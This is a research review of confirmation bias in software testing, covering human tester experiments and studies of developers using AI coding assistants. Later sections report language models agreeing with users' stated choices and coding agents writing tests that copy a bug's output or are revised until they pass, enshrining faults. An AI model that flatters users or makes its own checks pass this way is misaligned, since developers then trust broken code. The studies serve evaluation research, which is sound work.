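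The surplus of positive tests is not very stable. The follow-up tested 22 master's students on the bowling problem, and those using ordinary test-driven development wrote 124 positive tests and 108 negative ones, far from the four-to-one ratio of the early 1990s. The difference in detections was more stable. Across the whole class, 240 positive tests made 355 detections and 211 negative tests made 1,268, or about 1.5 and 6.0 per test.

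The reliability of these comparisons depends on how the researchers sorted the tests. Čaušević and colleagues carried over a rule from the classroom, that a negative test goes beyond what the requirements specify, but this rule is unclear. Suppose the requirements state that a bowling frame starts with ten pins and do not mention larger numbers. A test that enters eleven pins could count as negative, because the requirements don't specify how the program should respond, or as positive, because it checks a limit that they state. Such tests are likely to catch programs whose developers forgot the limit, so classifying them differently could change the 71% considerably.

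## Time pressure and the tests people design

Salman, Turhan and Vegas (2018) tried to avoid this ambiguity by using new terms for the two kinds of test in *A controlled experiment on time pressure and confirmation bias*. They ran the experiment at the University of Oulu in Finland and varied how much time people had.

Earlier research in psychology gave reason to expect that time pressure would matter. Ask and Granhag found in 2007 that criminal investigators under time pressure were more likely to keep their first view of a case and were less affected by later evidence. A tester's first view of a program usually comes from its specification, so a tester in a hurry might check what the document describes and skip the odd cases it leaves out.

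### Consistent and inconsistent tests

A test is specification-consistent if it checks behaviour that the specification states, and specification-inconsistent if it checks behaviour that the specification does not mention. Salman and colleagues give the example of a phone number field. If the specification states that the field does not accept letters, a test that enters letters is consistent, even though Leventhal's team would have counted it as negative because the input is invalid. If the specification states only that the field accepts digits, a test of whether it also accepts the plus sign in an international number is inconsistent.

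The name is slightly misleading, because an "inconsistent" test goes beyond the specification without contradicting it. The researchers discarded tests that did contradict it.

The specification in the experiment described MusicFone, a location-aware music player. It recommends artists based on the one playing, shows their upcoming concerts and plans a trip to the concerts of the artists the user selects. Some of its data comes from the website Last.fm. One student designed a test of the connection between the player and the Last.fm server. This test was inconsistent because the requirements describe the data but not the connection. A test of the trip planner for the case where the user moves to another place was also inconsistent.

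### Forty-two students and two time limits

The participants were first-year master's students on a course in software quality and testing. More than 80% had less than six months of testing experience. Before the experiment, they had lectures on functional testing and practised on a different specification. In every lecture, the teachers encouraged them to design inconsistent tests.

For the experiment, the participants worked on paper from the specification and a screenshot of MusicFone. For each test, they wrote a description, an input and the output they expected. They did not run the tests, because the researchers wanted to study how people think of them. The researchers also point out that professional testers often design tests before the code exists.

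Five postgraduates who tried the task beforehand took 45 minutes on average, so the researchers gave one group 30 minutes and the other 60. They assigned students to the groups at random. After 15 minutes, and every five minutes from then on, the experimenter told the 30-minute group how much time was left. The 60-minute group heard its time limit only at the start. The 30-minute group felt more rushed, with a median time pressure rating of 83 on a scale from 0 to 100, against 55 in the 60-minute group.

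The students designed 385 tests. The researchers discarded 14 as wrong, repeated or in conflict with the specification, including all three tests by one student. That left 371 tests by 42 students, 21 in each group.

To score each student, the researchers needed to know how many tests of each kind were possible. They drew up a list of 18 consistent and 37 inconsistent tests, then added 13 inconsistent ones that students had thought of and they had not. No student produced a consistent test that was missing from the list. The score is the difference between the shares of the two lists that a student covered:

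z = c/C − ic/IC

Here c and ic are the numbers of consistent and inconsistent tests the student designed, C is 18, and IC is 50. A student with 9 consistent tests and 2 inconsistent ones scores 9/18 − 2/50, or 0.46. The score can range from −1 to 1, and Salman and colleagues take zero to mean no confirmation bias.

All 42 students scored above zero, the lowest at 0.062. The raw counts also showed more consistent tests than inconsistent ones, with an effect size (r) of 0.598, where values above 0.5 are conventionally considered large. This figure mainly reflects how uniformly the students favoured consistent tests. It would have been only about 0.62 if every student had designed more consistent tests than inconsistent ones, by whatever margin. A few students designed almost equal numbers of each.

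The result is striking because the course had encouraged the opposite. But it doesn't show that the encouragement was useless. Every student received it, and students without it might have designed even fewer inconsistent tests.

### What the extra half hour produced

Time pressure made no detectable difference to the balance of consistent and inconsistent tests, measured by either counts (p = 0.10) or scores (p = 0.87). The students with 30 minutes designed 174 valid tests, and those with 60 minutes designed 197, only 13% more. Of the 23 additional tests, 21 were consistent. The longer session therefore added an average of one consistent test per student and about one inconsistent test for every ten students.

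Earlier experiments had found similar gains in speed. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review, describes one on manual testing in which people under time pressure were less effective overall but achieved more for the time they spent. In another, time pressure had no significant effect on the quality of the test cases people developed (p = 0.922), so those under pressure were again more efficient. The review also mentions a drop in defect detection in the second experiment, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.342). At Oulu, the hurried students worked at about 17 tests an hour and the others at about 9.

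Lack of time was therefore probably not the main reason the students neglected unstated behaviour. Six of the 21 students in the longer session finished early. Salman and colleagues suggest that the students struggled to think of more to test because MusicFone was complicated and unfamiliar and they had little testing experience. The students also did not get the satisfaction of finding a defect, because they ran no tests.

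They had not exhausted the specification either. The average student designed about nine tests, counting both kinds, and the list contained 18 consistent ones. If people start with the behaviour the specification describes and turn to unusual cases afterwards, most of these students may never have reached the unusual cases. An extra half hour would then mainly help them cover more of the specification, which is roughly what happened.

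### What the score measures

The students in the longer session had a slightly higher average score than the hurried ones, so by this measure they were more biased. They had done somewhat more testing of both kinds, and it is hard to see why that should count against them. Their score was higher because one more consistent test adds 1/18, while a tenth of an inconsistent test subtracts only 0.1/50, for a net rise of about 0.05.

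The score can also misrepresent the effect the experiment was designed to detect. Suppose a tester with plenty of time designs 10 consistent and 3 inconsistent tests, which gives a score of 0.50. Under pressure, the same tester drops 2 of the consistent tests and all 3 inconsistent ones. The score falls to 0.44, so the tester appears less biased even though they have dropped every test of unstated behaviour. The plain counts would show this change, so comparing them is more informative than comparing scores.

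Another difficulty is that a tester must score zero to count as unbiased. Someone who designs nine consistent and nine inconsistent tests scores 9/18 − 9/50, or 0.32, so an even split counts as clearly biased. Even three consistent and six inconsistent tests give a score just above zero. To score exactly zero, a tester has to cover the same share of both lists, and the inconsistent list is nearly three times as long. Nine tests picked at random from all 68 would include, on average, between two and three consistent ones.

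That standard is strange for someone with time for nine tests. It is sensible to check first that the player recommends artists and shows concerts at all, because a failure there would affect every user. So the fact that all 42 students scored above zero is weaker evidence than it sounds. The counts are better evidence because they compare the two kinds of test directly, but they also depend on the assumption that a good tester would have split the work more evenly.

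The length of the second list is also partly arbitrary, because nobody can write down everything a specification leaves out. Nine tests of each kind would have scored 0.26 with the researchers' original list of 37 inconsistent tests, and 0.41 with a list of 100. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that further experiments could lengthen the list and so make testers look more biased.

The score also depends heavily on the specification. If someone adds a sentence about plus signs to the phone field's specification, a test of the plus sign changes from inconsistent to consistent, although the tester does the same thing. With a complete specification, every sensible test would be consistent, IC would be zero and nobody could calculate the score. Salman and colleagues accept that confirming a complete specification does no harm, but they are concerned that specifications in industry are usually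 incomplete. The one they chose for MusicFone describes the required behaviour but covers less of what should happen otherwise.

The tests were not easy to sort, even with the new terms. Two of the researchers independently sorted 108 tests as consistent, inconsistent or to be discarded. Their agreement was 66% after correcting for chance, which means that they gave the same answer for about 77% of the tests. They settled their differences by discussion, and one of them then sorted all the tests. One confusing case was a test that checked whether the concerts on display belong to the artist the user clicked. They classed it as inconsistent, though a reader could reasonably think that a requirement to show an artist's concerts already covers it. Such disagreements are unlikely to reverse the overall preference for consistent tests, but they could easily outweigh a difference of two inconsistent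 tests between the groups.

Because the students never ran their tests, the experiment also can't show how much the missing tests would have found. Čaušević's experiments, in which tests that went beyond the requirements made more detections per test, suggest that the loss could be considerable. Salman and colleagues think that their way of sorting tests and Čaušević's might give the same results. But a test that goes beyond the specification can also be wrong. One student designed a test in which MusicFone should display a concert 500 km away but leave it out of the trip. The researchers discarded the test because the specification has no such limit, so a correct program would have failed it.

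The preference for consistent tests may not come from anything peculiar to human testers. De Alwis (2025), in *The comparison of confirmation bias between human software testers and ChatGPT*, compared tests designed by ChatGPT-4 with those from Oulu and its later replications. Like the human testers, ChatGPT-4 produced significantly more consistent tests than inconsistent ones, and its bias did not differ significantly from theirs. This fits the idea from the early think-aloud study that the specification supplies the hypotheses, since a language model has no deadline. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the model was trained on text written by people and may reproduce their habits.

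### Three replications

Salman and colleagues warned in 2018 that their sample might be too small to reveal an effect of time pressure. In *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (2023), Salman, Turhan and colleagues reported three replications, one internal (usually meaning by the original experimenters) and two external, and analysed them together with the original experiment. In the joint analysis, testers again showed significant confirmation bias, but this time it increased significantly under time pressure.

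The two results are compatible. The Oulu experiment had 21 students in each group, which gave it slightly less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation). Its published figures imply that the hurried students scored about 0.05 lower on average than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.15 lower to 0.04 higher. The experiment therefore could not rule out a small increase in bias under time pressure, which a larger set of experiments could detect.

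Sample size is probably not the whole explanation. The Oulu scores tended toward less bias under time pressure, so if the joint analysis used the same score, the evidence for an increase must have come from the replications. Salman and colleagues found that results differed between sites, but none of the site-specific variables they examined had a detectable effect. Time pressure may affect the bias a good deal in some groups and hardly at all in others, for reasons nobody has identified. The joint result is better evidence that time pressure can increase the bias than that it will in a particular team.

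The increase may also have different causes. Hurried testers might drop their inconsistent tests, or they might never think of any. A team that allowed more time would get the tests back in the first case, but in the second it might get only more consistent tests, which is mostly what the extra half hour at Oulu produced.

In a 2019 dissertation, *The effects of confirmation bias and time pressure in software testing*, Salman suggested that automated testing might ease the problem by running test suites quickly. That would save time on running tests, but the imbalance at Oulu arose while people were designing them. The 2023 paper more specifically recommends leaving consistent tests to automation and using manual testing for inconsistent ones, which at least settles in advance how people will use the time they save. The recommendation is based on the experiments, but they did not test it.

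### What professional testers said

Unlike students in a classroom, working testers have release dates to meet and colleagues waiting for them. For *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?* (2022), Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues interviewed twelve software testers about what leads them to confirm that a program works or to look for ways it fails. The researchers used grounded theory, a method of building an explanation from what people say instead of starting with a fixed hypothesis. They identified twenty antecedents, or factors that lead to one behaviour or the other, and grouped them into nine categories.

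The two major categories of antecedents were experience and time. Time pressure led testers towards confirming tests and added to the confirming effect of antecedents in other categories. According to the University of Oulu's summary of Salman's dissertation, test engineers under time pressure compromise on testing meant to reveal errors. Experience led testers to look for failures, as did some features of the testing process, such as having other members of the project team review the tests.

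Experience also determined which kind of behaviour came first. The order matters when a deadline cuts testing short. Even if two testers planned the same tests, one who starts with the specified behaviour will miss the unusual cases, while one who starts with likely failures will miss some of the routine checks.

This may explain why the interviews suggest a strong effect of time pressure when the Oulu experiment found none. The professionals presumably plan some failure-seeking tests, which they can drop when time is short. The students designed so few inconsistent tests in either session that time pressure could hardly reduce the number. Salman and colleagues mention that the low numbers in both groups may have affected the comparison. If this explanation is right, time pressure should harm testing most among testers who would otherwise test well, and an experiment with experienced testers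 could check that.

The finding about experience seems to conflict with Calikli and Bener's finding that years of work made no significant difference to puzzle scores. Both can be right if experience teaches testers where programs tend to break without changing how they reason about number sequences or cards. For example, a tester who has seen a trip planner fail when the user moved will check for that failure in the next one. This explanation would also fit the early experiments, in which more expert testers showed less positive test bias.

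Interviews are weaker evidence about causes than experiments, though. The testers described what they believed had influenced them, and a lack of time is easier to admit than a lack of ideas. All twelve came from a single context, where dedicated teams handle higher-level testing, such as checks of a whole system. The study did not cover developers who test their own code, who may have different reasons for testing only the cases they expect to work.

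People may also misjudge how time pressure affects their testing. In *Effect of Time-pressure on Perceived and Actual Performance in Functional Software Testing*, Salman and Turhan (2018) ran two experiments with 87 graduate students and compared how well the students thought they had done with how well they did. Time pressure affected their actual performance but not their assessments of it. A manager who asks a hurried tester whether the testing was thorough may therefore get the same answer as from one who had enough time.

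## Developers deciding whether to accept an assistant's code

The testers in the earlier experiments knew they were testing. Developers who work with an AI assistant make similar judgements many times an hour when they keep, change or discard the code it offers, but they do not think of these judgements as tests. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched developers make these decisions and recorded the steps at which a bias seemed to influence them.

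### Fourteen developers and 2,013 actions

The researchers observed seven students and seven professionals over Zoom for an hour each. The developers worked on their own or open-source projects with an assistant of their choice, usually ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot. They thought aloud as they worked and then answered questions about what they had been trying to do.

The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as reading, editing, running code or writing a prompt, and 808 of these involved a language model. They used what the developer did, said and typed to decide whether any of 15 categories of bias applied to each action. When they disagreed, they discussed the action until they agreed. They had built the categories with a cognitive psychologist by reducing a list of 239 biases to 90 that seemed relevant and grouping these by their effect on decisions. They also marked reversed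 actions, which the developer later had to undo, redo or discard.

The paper describes its most prominent figure, 56.4%, in two different ways. According to the abstract, 56.4% of the biased actions were interactions with a language model. According to the introduction, 56.4% of the actions involving a model were biased. The counts support the introduction, because 456 of the 808 actions with a model were biased (56.4%). Those 456 actions make up 46.4% of all 983 biased actions.

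Of the 1,205 actions without a model, 527 (43.7%) were biased, so bias was about 13 percentage points more common when a model was involved. The difference is highly significant in the researchers' test, but the test assumes that the actions are independent. They came from only 14 people, and one mistaken idea can produce a string of biased actions, so the evidence is weaker than the test result suggests.

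Four of the categories bear on how developers check code. An action can belong to more than one.

| Category | What the developer does | Actions with a model | Share of the 808 | Later reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief confirmation | Chooses or interprets according to prior beliefs | 77 | 9.5% | 26 (34%) |
| Suggester preference | Prefers an automated suggestion without evidence that it is better | 102 | 12.6% | 22 (22%) |
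| Fixation | Sticks to a first assumption despite contrary evidence | 76 | 9.4% | 33 (43%) |
| Instant gratification | Takes the quick solution despite later costs | 156 | 19.3% | 46 (29%) |

Belief confirmation, the closest to confirmation bias, appeared in eight of the 14 sessions. One developer accepted ChatGPT's suggestion of the charting library Chart.js because they already had it in mind and thought it was popular. Another developer received a faulty debugging suggestion from ChatGPT and then dismissed its later, correct answer as faulty too.

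The second case is clearly a mistake, but the first may not be. A popular library that the developer already knows is often a sensible choice, and an observer can't easily tell whether someone chose it for good reasons or out of habit. The count of 77 actions therefore depends heavily on the judgement of the people who labelled them. It is also weak evidence about positive test bias, because the researchers did not classify test inputs.

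Developers reversed biased actions only slightly more often than others. Among the actions with a model, they reversed 29.8% of the biased ones and, by subtraction, about 29.0% of the rest. They reversed actions involving fixation significantly more often. In one case of fixation, a developer copied code for reading a file, got an error and kept duplicating the same code, blaming the programming environment, before noticing that the file path was wrong.

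Actions that developers rarely reverse may still be harmful. If a developer accepts code because it runs and the bug appears a week later, the action counts as unreversed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that reversals give only a lower bound on the harm. Reversals are better for detecting mistakes that cause trouble within the hour, such as fixation, than mistakes that leave a hidden bug. This could partly explain why suggester preference had such a low reversal rate, though the assistants may also have been right most of the time.

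The researchers then surveyed 22 other developers, describing a scenario for each category and asking how often developers experience it. More than half said belief confirmation, fixation and instant gratification happen often or always. Suggester preference did not reach that level, although it was the second most common category in the sessions with a model. Two categories that did reach it never appeared in the sessions. Developers' impressions may therefore be a poor guide to which biases affect them, although the two groups were small and did different work.

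### The same categories before AI assistants

One of the researchers, Souti Chattopadhyay, had earlier led a similar study of developers working without such assistants. For *A Tale from the Trenches* (2020), Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues observed ten developers at an American software start-up during ordinary work and sorted their biases into ten categories. Zhou and colleagues first applied these categories to their own sessions, so the two studies can be roughly compared.

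| | 2020, without assistants | 2026, with assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 2,084 | 2,013 |
| Biased actions | 953 (46%) | 949 (47%) |
| Biased actions later reversed | 759 (80%) | 257 (27%) |
| Other actions later reversed | 345 (31%) | 248 (23%) |
| Actions showing preconceptions | 115 | 152 |
| Actions relying on tools or other outside sources without evaluating them | 76 | 338 |

The overall share of biased actions was almost the same, but the strong link between bias and reversal disappeared. Assistants may have reduced the need to backtrack, as Zhou and colleagues suggest. The 2020 study may also have overstated the link. Its developers reversed all 76 actions in which they relied on a source uncritically, all 62 in which they kept a default option, and 72 of the 73 that the researchers classed as optimistic. Rates this near 100% suggest that the researchers recognised some biases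 partly because the developer later had to undo the work. Preconceptions, the category that includes confirmation bias, had the lowest reversal rate, at 69 of 115 actions.

Uncritical reliance on outside sources increased the most and was more than four times as common in 2026. Preconceptions rose much less. This would make sense if assistants mainly lead developers to trust the tool too much, and do less to strengthen their existing beliefs. However, the two studies had different participants, projects and coders, and neither included a control group, so assistants are only one possible cause of the change.

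### What one successful run can rule out

Instant gratification includes accepting code without reflection because it runs at first. A first run is normally a positive test, often on the example the developer had in mind when writing the prompt. A successful run rules out only the faults that input would have revealed. For example, the faulty leap-year function would pass a first run on 2024.

How reassuring a successful run should be depends on how many faulty programs would also have passed. Let p be the developer's confidence beforehand that the code is correct, and q the chance that a faulty version would pass. If a correct version always passes, then

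P(correct given a pass) = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose the developer is 70% confident that the code is correct before running it. A successful run raises this to 92% if only 2 in 10 faulty versions would pass, but to just 72% if 9 in 10 would. As assistants get better at producing code that runs, the remaining faults are probably more often ones that a first run would miss. A developer who learned to rely on a first run when assistants often produced broken code may now be giving it too much weight.

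One professional in the 2026 sessions wanted to build a web dashboard without dealing with HTML. They asked ChatGPT for a complete solution in Python and pasted it in without review. When it failed, they switched to another assistant, Phind, and kept pasting code until a version ran without an error, which took seven minutes. The researchers classed this as suggester preference, but the developer stopped searching because the code ran. One successful run gives very little evidence about how the code handles other inputs.

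Developers sometimes stopped checking too early even before they had AI assistants. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that participants were most optimistic just after a first check succeeded, and then made larger changes without verifying them thoroughly. One participant moved files while restructuring code, saw no editor warnings and decided the job was done. The program later failed because some file paths were out of date.

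### Protecting a belief and adopting one

Confirmation bias can lead a developer to accept bad code, and so can over-trust in a machine, which researchers usually call automation bias. With confirmation bias, the developer clings to a belief they already hold, while with automation bias they adopt the machine's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. People with confirmation bias also discount contradictory information, which makes the two sound alike.

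Confirmation bias and over-trust are easiest to tell apart when the developer and the assistant disagree. Confirmation bias then leads the developer to reject the assistant's answer even if it is right, as with the dismissed debugging suggestion, while over-trust leads the developer to accept it even if it is wrong. When the developer and the assistant agree, both biases lead to acceptance, and an observer can't tell which is responsible. Suppose a developer believes that every fourth year is a leap year, and the assistant writes a function that follows the same rule. The developer may accept the function because it fits that belief or because the assistant wrote it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of AI in pathology, cites the term "false confirmation" for such cases, in which wrong advice reinforces a person's own mistake.

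The pathology study describes earlier research in other fields, in which teachers were reluctant to accept AI predictions that contradicted their beliefs about their students, and medical practitioners favoured outputs that matched their own judgement. Advice that agrees with people can also make them more confident without giving them much reason to be. *What's the Difference?* (2026), which concerns self-diagnosis with AI, cites experiments in which people made a numerical estimate and then received advice. Advice close to their estimate made them more confident even when they barely changed the estimate, and the effect weakened as the advice got further from it.

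A developer often has no opinion about a piece of code until the assistant produces it, so their position differs from a doctor's or a teacher's. They may adopt the belief that the code works from the assistant, then test the code only on inputs where they expect it to succeed. In that case the belief comes from over-trust, and confirmation bias makes the developer less likely to find evidence against it. The two would be hard to separate in a recording of someone at work, and the researchers assigned more than one category to 393 of the 983 biased actions in their study.

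### Asking a model "Am I right?"

Some developers check an idea about the code by asking the assistant. The model then serves as the test oracle, and its answer is useful only if it depends more on the code than on the wording of the question.

Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?*, built a benchmark called PROBE-SWE to measure how wording affects a model's answers. Each item is a software dilemma with two options, written in two versions. One version is neutral, and the other adds a phrase that favours the wrong option, such as a remark that this option has worked before. They translated both versions into a logic program to check that the right answer and the number of reasoning steps stayed the same, then counted how often a model changed its answer between versions.

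All six models tested were sensitive to all eight kinds of biased wording, with average rates from 5.9% to 35.3%. When the wording was meant to trigger confirmation bias, the rate of changed answers was about 34 percentage points higher for the dilemmas that needed the most reasoning steps than for those that needed the fewest.

In a follow-up, *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering*, Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli (2026) tried to reduce the effect by changing the instructions. Across all eight kinds of wording, models changed their answers in about 12.9% of pairs without special instructions and in 16.1% when told to reason step by step. The rate fell to about 6.3% when they were told to state the relevant good practices first, use these to justify the decision and avoid cognitive biases. The improvement on the hardest dilemmas was smaller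 and not statistically significant.

These were small, inexpensive models, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, so the rates may not apply to current leading ones. The forced choice between two options may also exaggerate the effect. For two of the models, the researchers took 40 dilemmas on which the wording had changed the answer and asked "What do you suggest?" instead of offering two options. The recommendation then changed in only 40% of them, even without the special instructions. Some of that drop is expected, because the researchers had picked dilemmas the models had already failed.

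The follow-up also looked for such wording in DevGPT, a collection of 35,784 prompts that developers had sent to ChatGPT. A classifier picked out prompts likely to contain biased wording, and a language model narrowed these to 5,269 about coding and then to 239 candidates. One of the researchers read the candidates and confirmed 97. In 30 of these, the developer asked for agreement, for instance by giving a reason for removing a condition from the code and adding "Am I right?"

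Those 30 are 0.57% of the 5,269 coding prompts. Sovrano and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, because they counted only explicit phrases and did not check the prompts that the classifier had passed over. The count of 30 is therefore a minimum, but 0.57% is not a minimum for coding prompts in general, because the 5,269 include only prompts already flagged as suspicious. The 30 are less than 0.1% of the whole collection. Openly asking for agreement therefore seems to be rare, though developers can reveal the answer they hope for in many other ways.

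Newer models may also be less likely to agree when a question ends in "right?" *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on 20 everyday decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Agreement was 7 percentage points lower on average when the question ended in "right?" than when it was the neutral "Is Luna the better choice?" Older models tended to agree more with the "right?" version, while newer ones tended to agree less. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

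If the same holds for code, a recent model may answer "This is correct, right?" fairly cautiously but readily say yes to "I've fixed the bug. Does it work now?" This is uncertain because Parikh chose decisions with two defensible answers, such as a cat's name, where agreeing is not a mistake. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) warns that a model may confirm that code is clean because the prompt suggests it. Asking for an input on which the code fails would at least avoid giving the model an opinion to agree with.

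### How people say they check generated code

Most people who use generated code have never been observed in a study, so the evidence about them comes from what they report. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 accounts by scientists who program, nearly all in the United States. Each scientist described one recent task they had used an AI tool for and how they decided the result was acceptable.

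| Check reported | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot or other visual output | 16.2% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used unit tests or a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague or other person | 2.0% |

The researchers counted only checks that people explicitly mentioned. Someone who described looking at a plot must have run the code but wasn't counted as having run it, so more than 52.8% ran their code. Running it was the only reported check in 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging, where people often just wanted to see that the original error had gone. This is a reasonable first check, but it doesn't show whether the fix broke something else.

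Some of the scientists checked more cleverly. One made two small data files for which the right answer was easy to work out, and so had a reliable answer to compare the output with. Another mentioned testing edge cases, the unusual inputs on which programs often fail. However, the accounts don't always include the purpose of a run, so they can't be used to calculate a ratio of positive to negative tests.

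The scientists' confidence in their evaluation was related to their confidence in the AI tool (correlation 0.33) and in their own ability to do the task without it (0.30), but not reliably to which checks they reported or how many. Someone who trusts the tool may therefore feel sure they have checked its code well, whatever checks they did. Scientists with more years of programming experience were more confident in their evaluations, but their checks were not detectably different.

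Professional developers may be more careful, but there is less detailed evidence about them. In interviews for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), one developer described reading generated code first and running it only if it seemed reliable, while another relied mainly on manual testing. Several said developers are more lenient with internal or experimental code than with production code. For *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), Määttä, Arif and colleagues have collected 163 survey responses in Finland and plan to interview 20 to 50 professionals, but they have not yet published results.

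Most of this evidence concerns chat assistants, which leave the developer to run the code. A coding agent may have already run the code and may also have written tests for it, so the developer learns less from a first successful run. Agents also take actions that may leave no trace in the code, such as running a command that deletes data. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The respondents were not a representative sample, and people may overstate how careful they are, so the true figure could well be higher.

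## When the agent that wrote the code also writes its tests

Coding agents often deliver a change with passing tests they wrote for it. Those tests are weaker evidence that the change is correct if the expected results came from the code itself, because the agent may have copied a bug's output as the right answer.

Suppose an agent writes a leap-year function that checks only for divisibility by 4, then writes tests for it. The agent includes 1900, which is a good input, but gets the expected result by running the function. The function returns "true", so the agent writes an assertion that 1900 was a leap year. The test passes because its expected result came from the faulty function. If someone later adds the rule about century years, the test will fail and make the corrected function look broken.

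The agent can arrive at the same test in other ways. It might write the correct expectation first, see the test fail, and change the expectation to make the suite pass. Or it might misread the specification and repeat the mistake in both the code and the test, like the tester who half-remembers the leap-year rule. Either way, the input is fine but the oracle is wrong. Positive test bias concerns the choice of inputs, so a suite can be free of it and still have this fault.

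Some older tools deliberately take a test's expected results from the code being tested. EvoSuite, which generates tests for Java programs without a language model, records the code's current behaviour as the expected result. Such tests are useful for regression testing, which checks that later changes have not altered existing behaviour, but their expected results are correct only if that behaviour was right.

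### Tests that follow the code

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) examined whether language models have the same limitation. The researchers used four models, all now old. In one experiment, they gave a model a Java method, a test and an assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. They presented correct assertions, sometimes with the original method and sometimes with a version containing an injected bug. A bug doesn't change what a program should do, so the model's answer should have been the same in both cases.

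When shown the whole class, the models accepted between 44% and 81% of the correct assertions if the code was right, and between 37% and 72% if it had a bug. Each model's acceptance rate dropped by between 7 and 16 percentage points. Konstantinou and colleagues concluded that model-written test oracles mainly capture what a program does, not what it should do.

That conclusion is a little strong for the evidence. The models also rejected many correct assertions about correct code, which copying a bug can't explain. When the models wrote assertions themselves, the code was always correct, so that part of the study could not reveal a copied bug. The models also used clues about the programmer's intent. Replacing descriptive test and variable names with ones like "test0" and "var1" lowered their accuracy by up to 15 points.

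Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) later tested the copying directly in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write short Python programs, and kept the programs that ran but gave wrong outputs. They then asked the models for tests. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

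The models' tests detected 25% of the faults when the models saw only the task description, but about 14% when the request for tests came after the faulty code in the same conversation. The second setup resembles a user asking an assistant for a function and then for tests of it.

The description was still in that conversation, but models seem to make little use of it once they have the code. In new conversations, tests written from both the code and the description detected only 1.9 points more faults on average than tests written from the code alone, and the difference was not significant for any model. Telling the models to reason step by step or check their own tests did not make up for the harm.

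The models that saw the code wrote at least as many tests and tested at least as much of the program. With or without the code, the tests ran at least 95% of the program's lines on average. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than tests written with the code, yet they detected more faults. So the tests written with the code frequently ran the program on an input that triggered the bug, but asserted the wrong result.

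The detection rates are low partly because the researchers chose difficult faults. They left out any program that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, and kept the hardest remaining one for each task. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the harm done by seeing faulty code than of how many bugs such tests find in general. It also included only faulty programs, and seeing the code could help a model test a correct one.

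### What happens to such tests later

A test that records a bug may do more harm after the change is merged, when it joins the suite that protects the project. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, followed such tests through the later history of the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas.

Researchers took 145 merged pull requests and injected small faults near the changed code, such as a reversed comparison. They kept faults that the project's own tests missed but that some other test could catch. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the faulty version, and it wrote a test for the changed lines, revising the test until it passed, up to six times. The researchers ran each test on both the faulty code and the original.

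| Kind of test | Faulty code | Original code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones, partly because of the procedure. The model had to revise any test that failed on the faulty code, so only tests that still failed after all the revisions could count as fault-revealing. Ordinary tools would have discarded even those. Charoosaei and colleagues point out that when the code is faulty, a tool that requires tests to pass can keep only weak tests or fault-enforcing ones.

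In one case from SciPy, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call with default settings raised an error, and the generated test asserted that it should. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests checked for some kind of error. Someone skimming the suite could easily mistake these for careful negative tests.

By the end of the period studied, between 83% and 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. These high rates are not very surprising, because the researchers put the fault back into each later version of the project, and a test should give the same result if nobody changes the function it tests. Most of the remaining cases ended because developers had rewritten the faulty lines.

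More worryingly, the projects' own tests rarely caught the faults later. A developer's test eventually failed on the fault in 36% of cases in SciPy, but in only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. The faults were artificial, and the model was small and saw the code and the changes but no separate statement of their purpose. A stronger model with a good description of the change might copy fewer bugs.

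### A mail function that does nothing

A test can also be useless without recording a bug. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, gave agents 90 test-writing tasks in real projects. The researchers checked the results with a form of mutation testing, which means breaking a program on purpose to see whether its tests fail. The agents' tests had to pass on the working code and fail when the researchers replaced the relevant code with a stub that does nothing.

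In one task, GPT-5.4 wrote a test for the mail-handling function of paperless-ngx, a document manager that can process incoming mail. The test used a mailbox whose messages had already been seen. It asserted that the function returned 0, that a count of calls was 0, and that the mailbox still held two messages. The researchers then replaced the function's whole body with "return 0". All three assertions were true of this stub, so the test passed.

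The tests in the reference solution use situations in which the function has to do something. In one, unread messages should become read, which raises the count of calls from 0 to 2. In the other, deleting messages should shrink the mailbox from three messages to one. A function that does nothing fails both tests.

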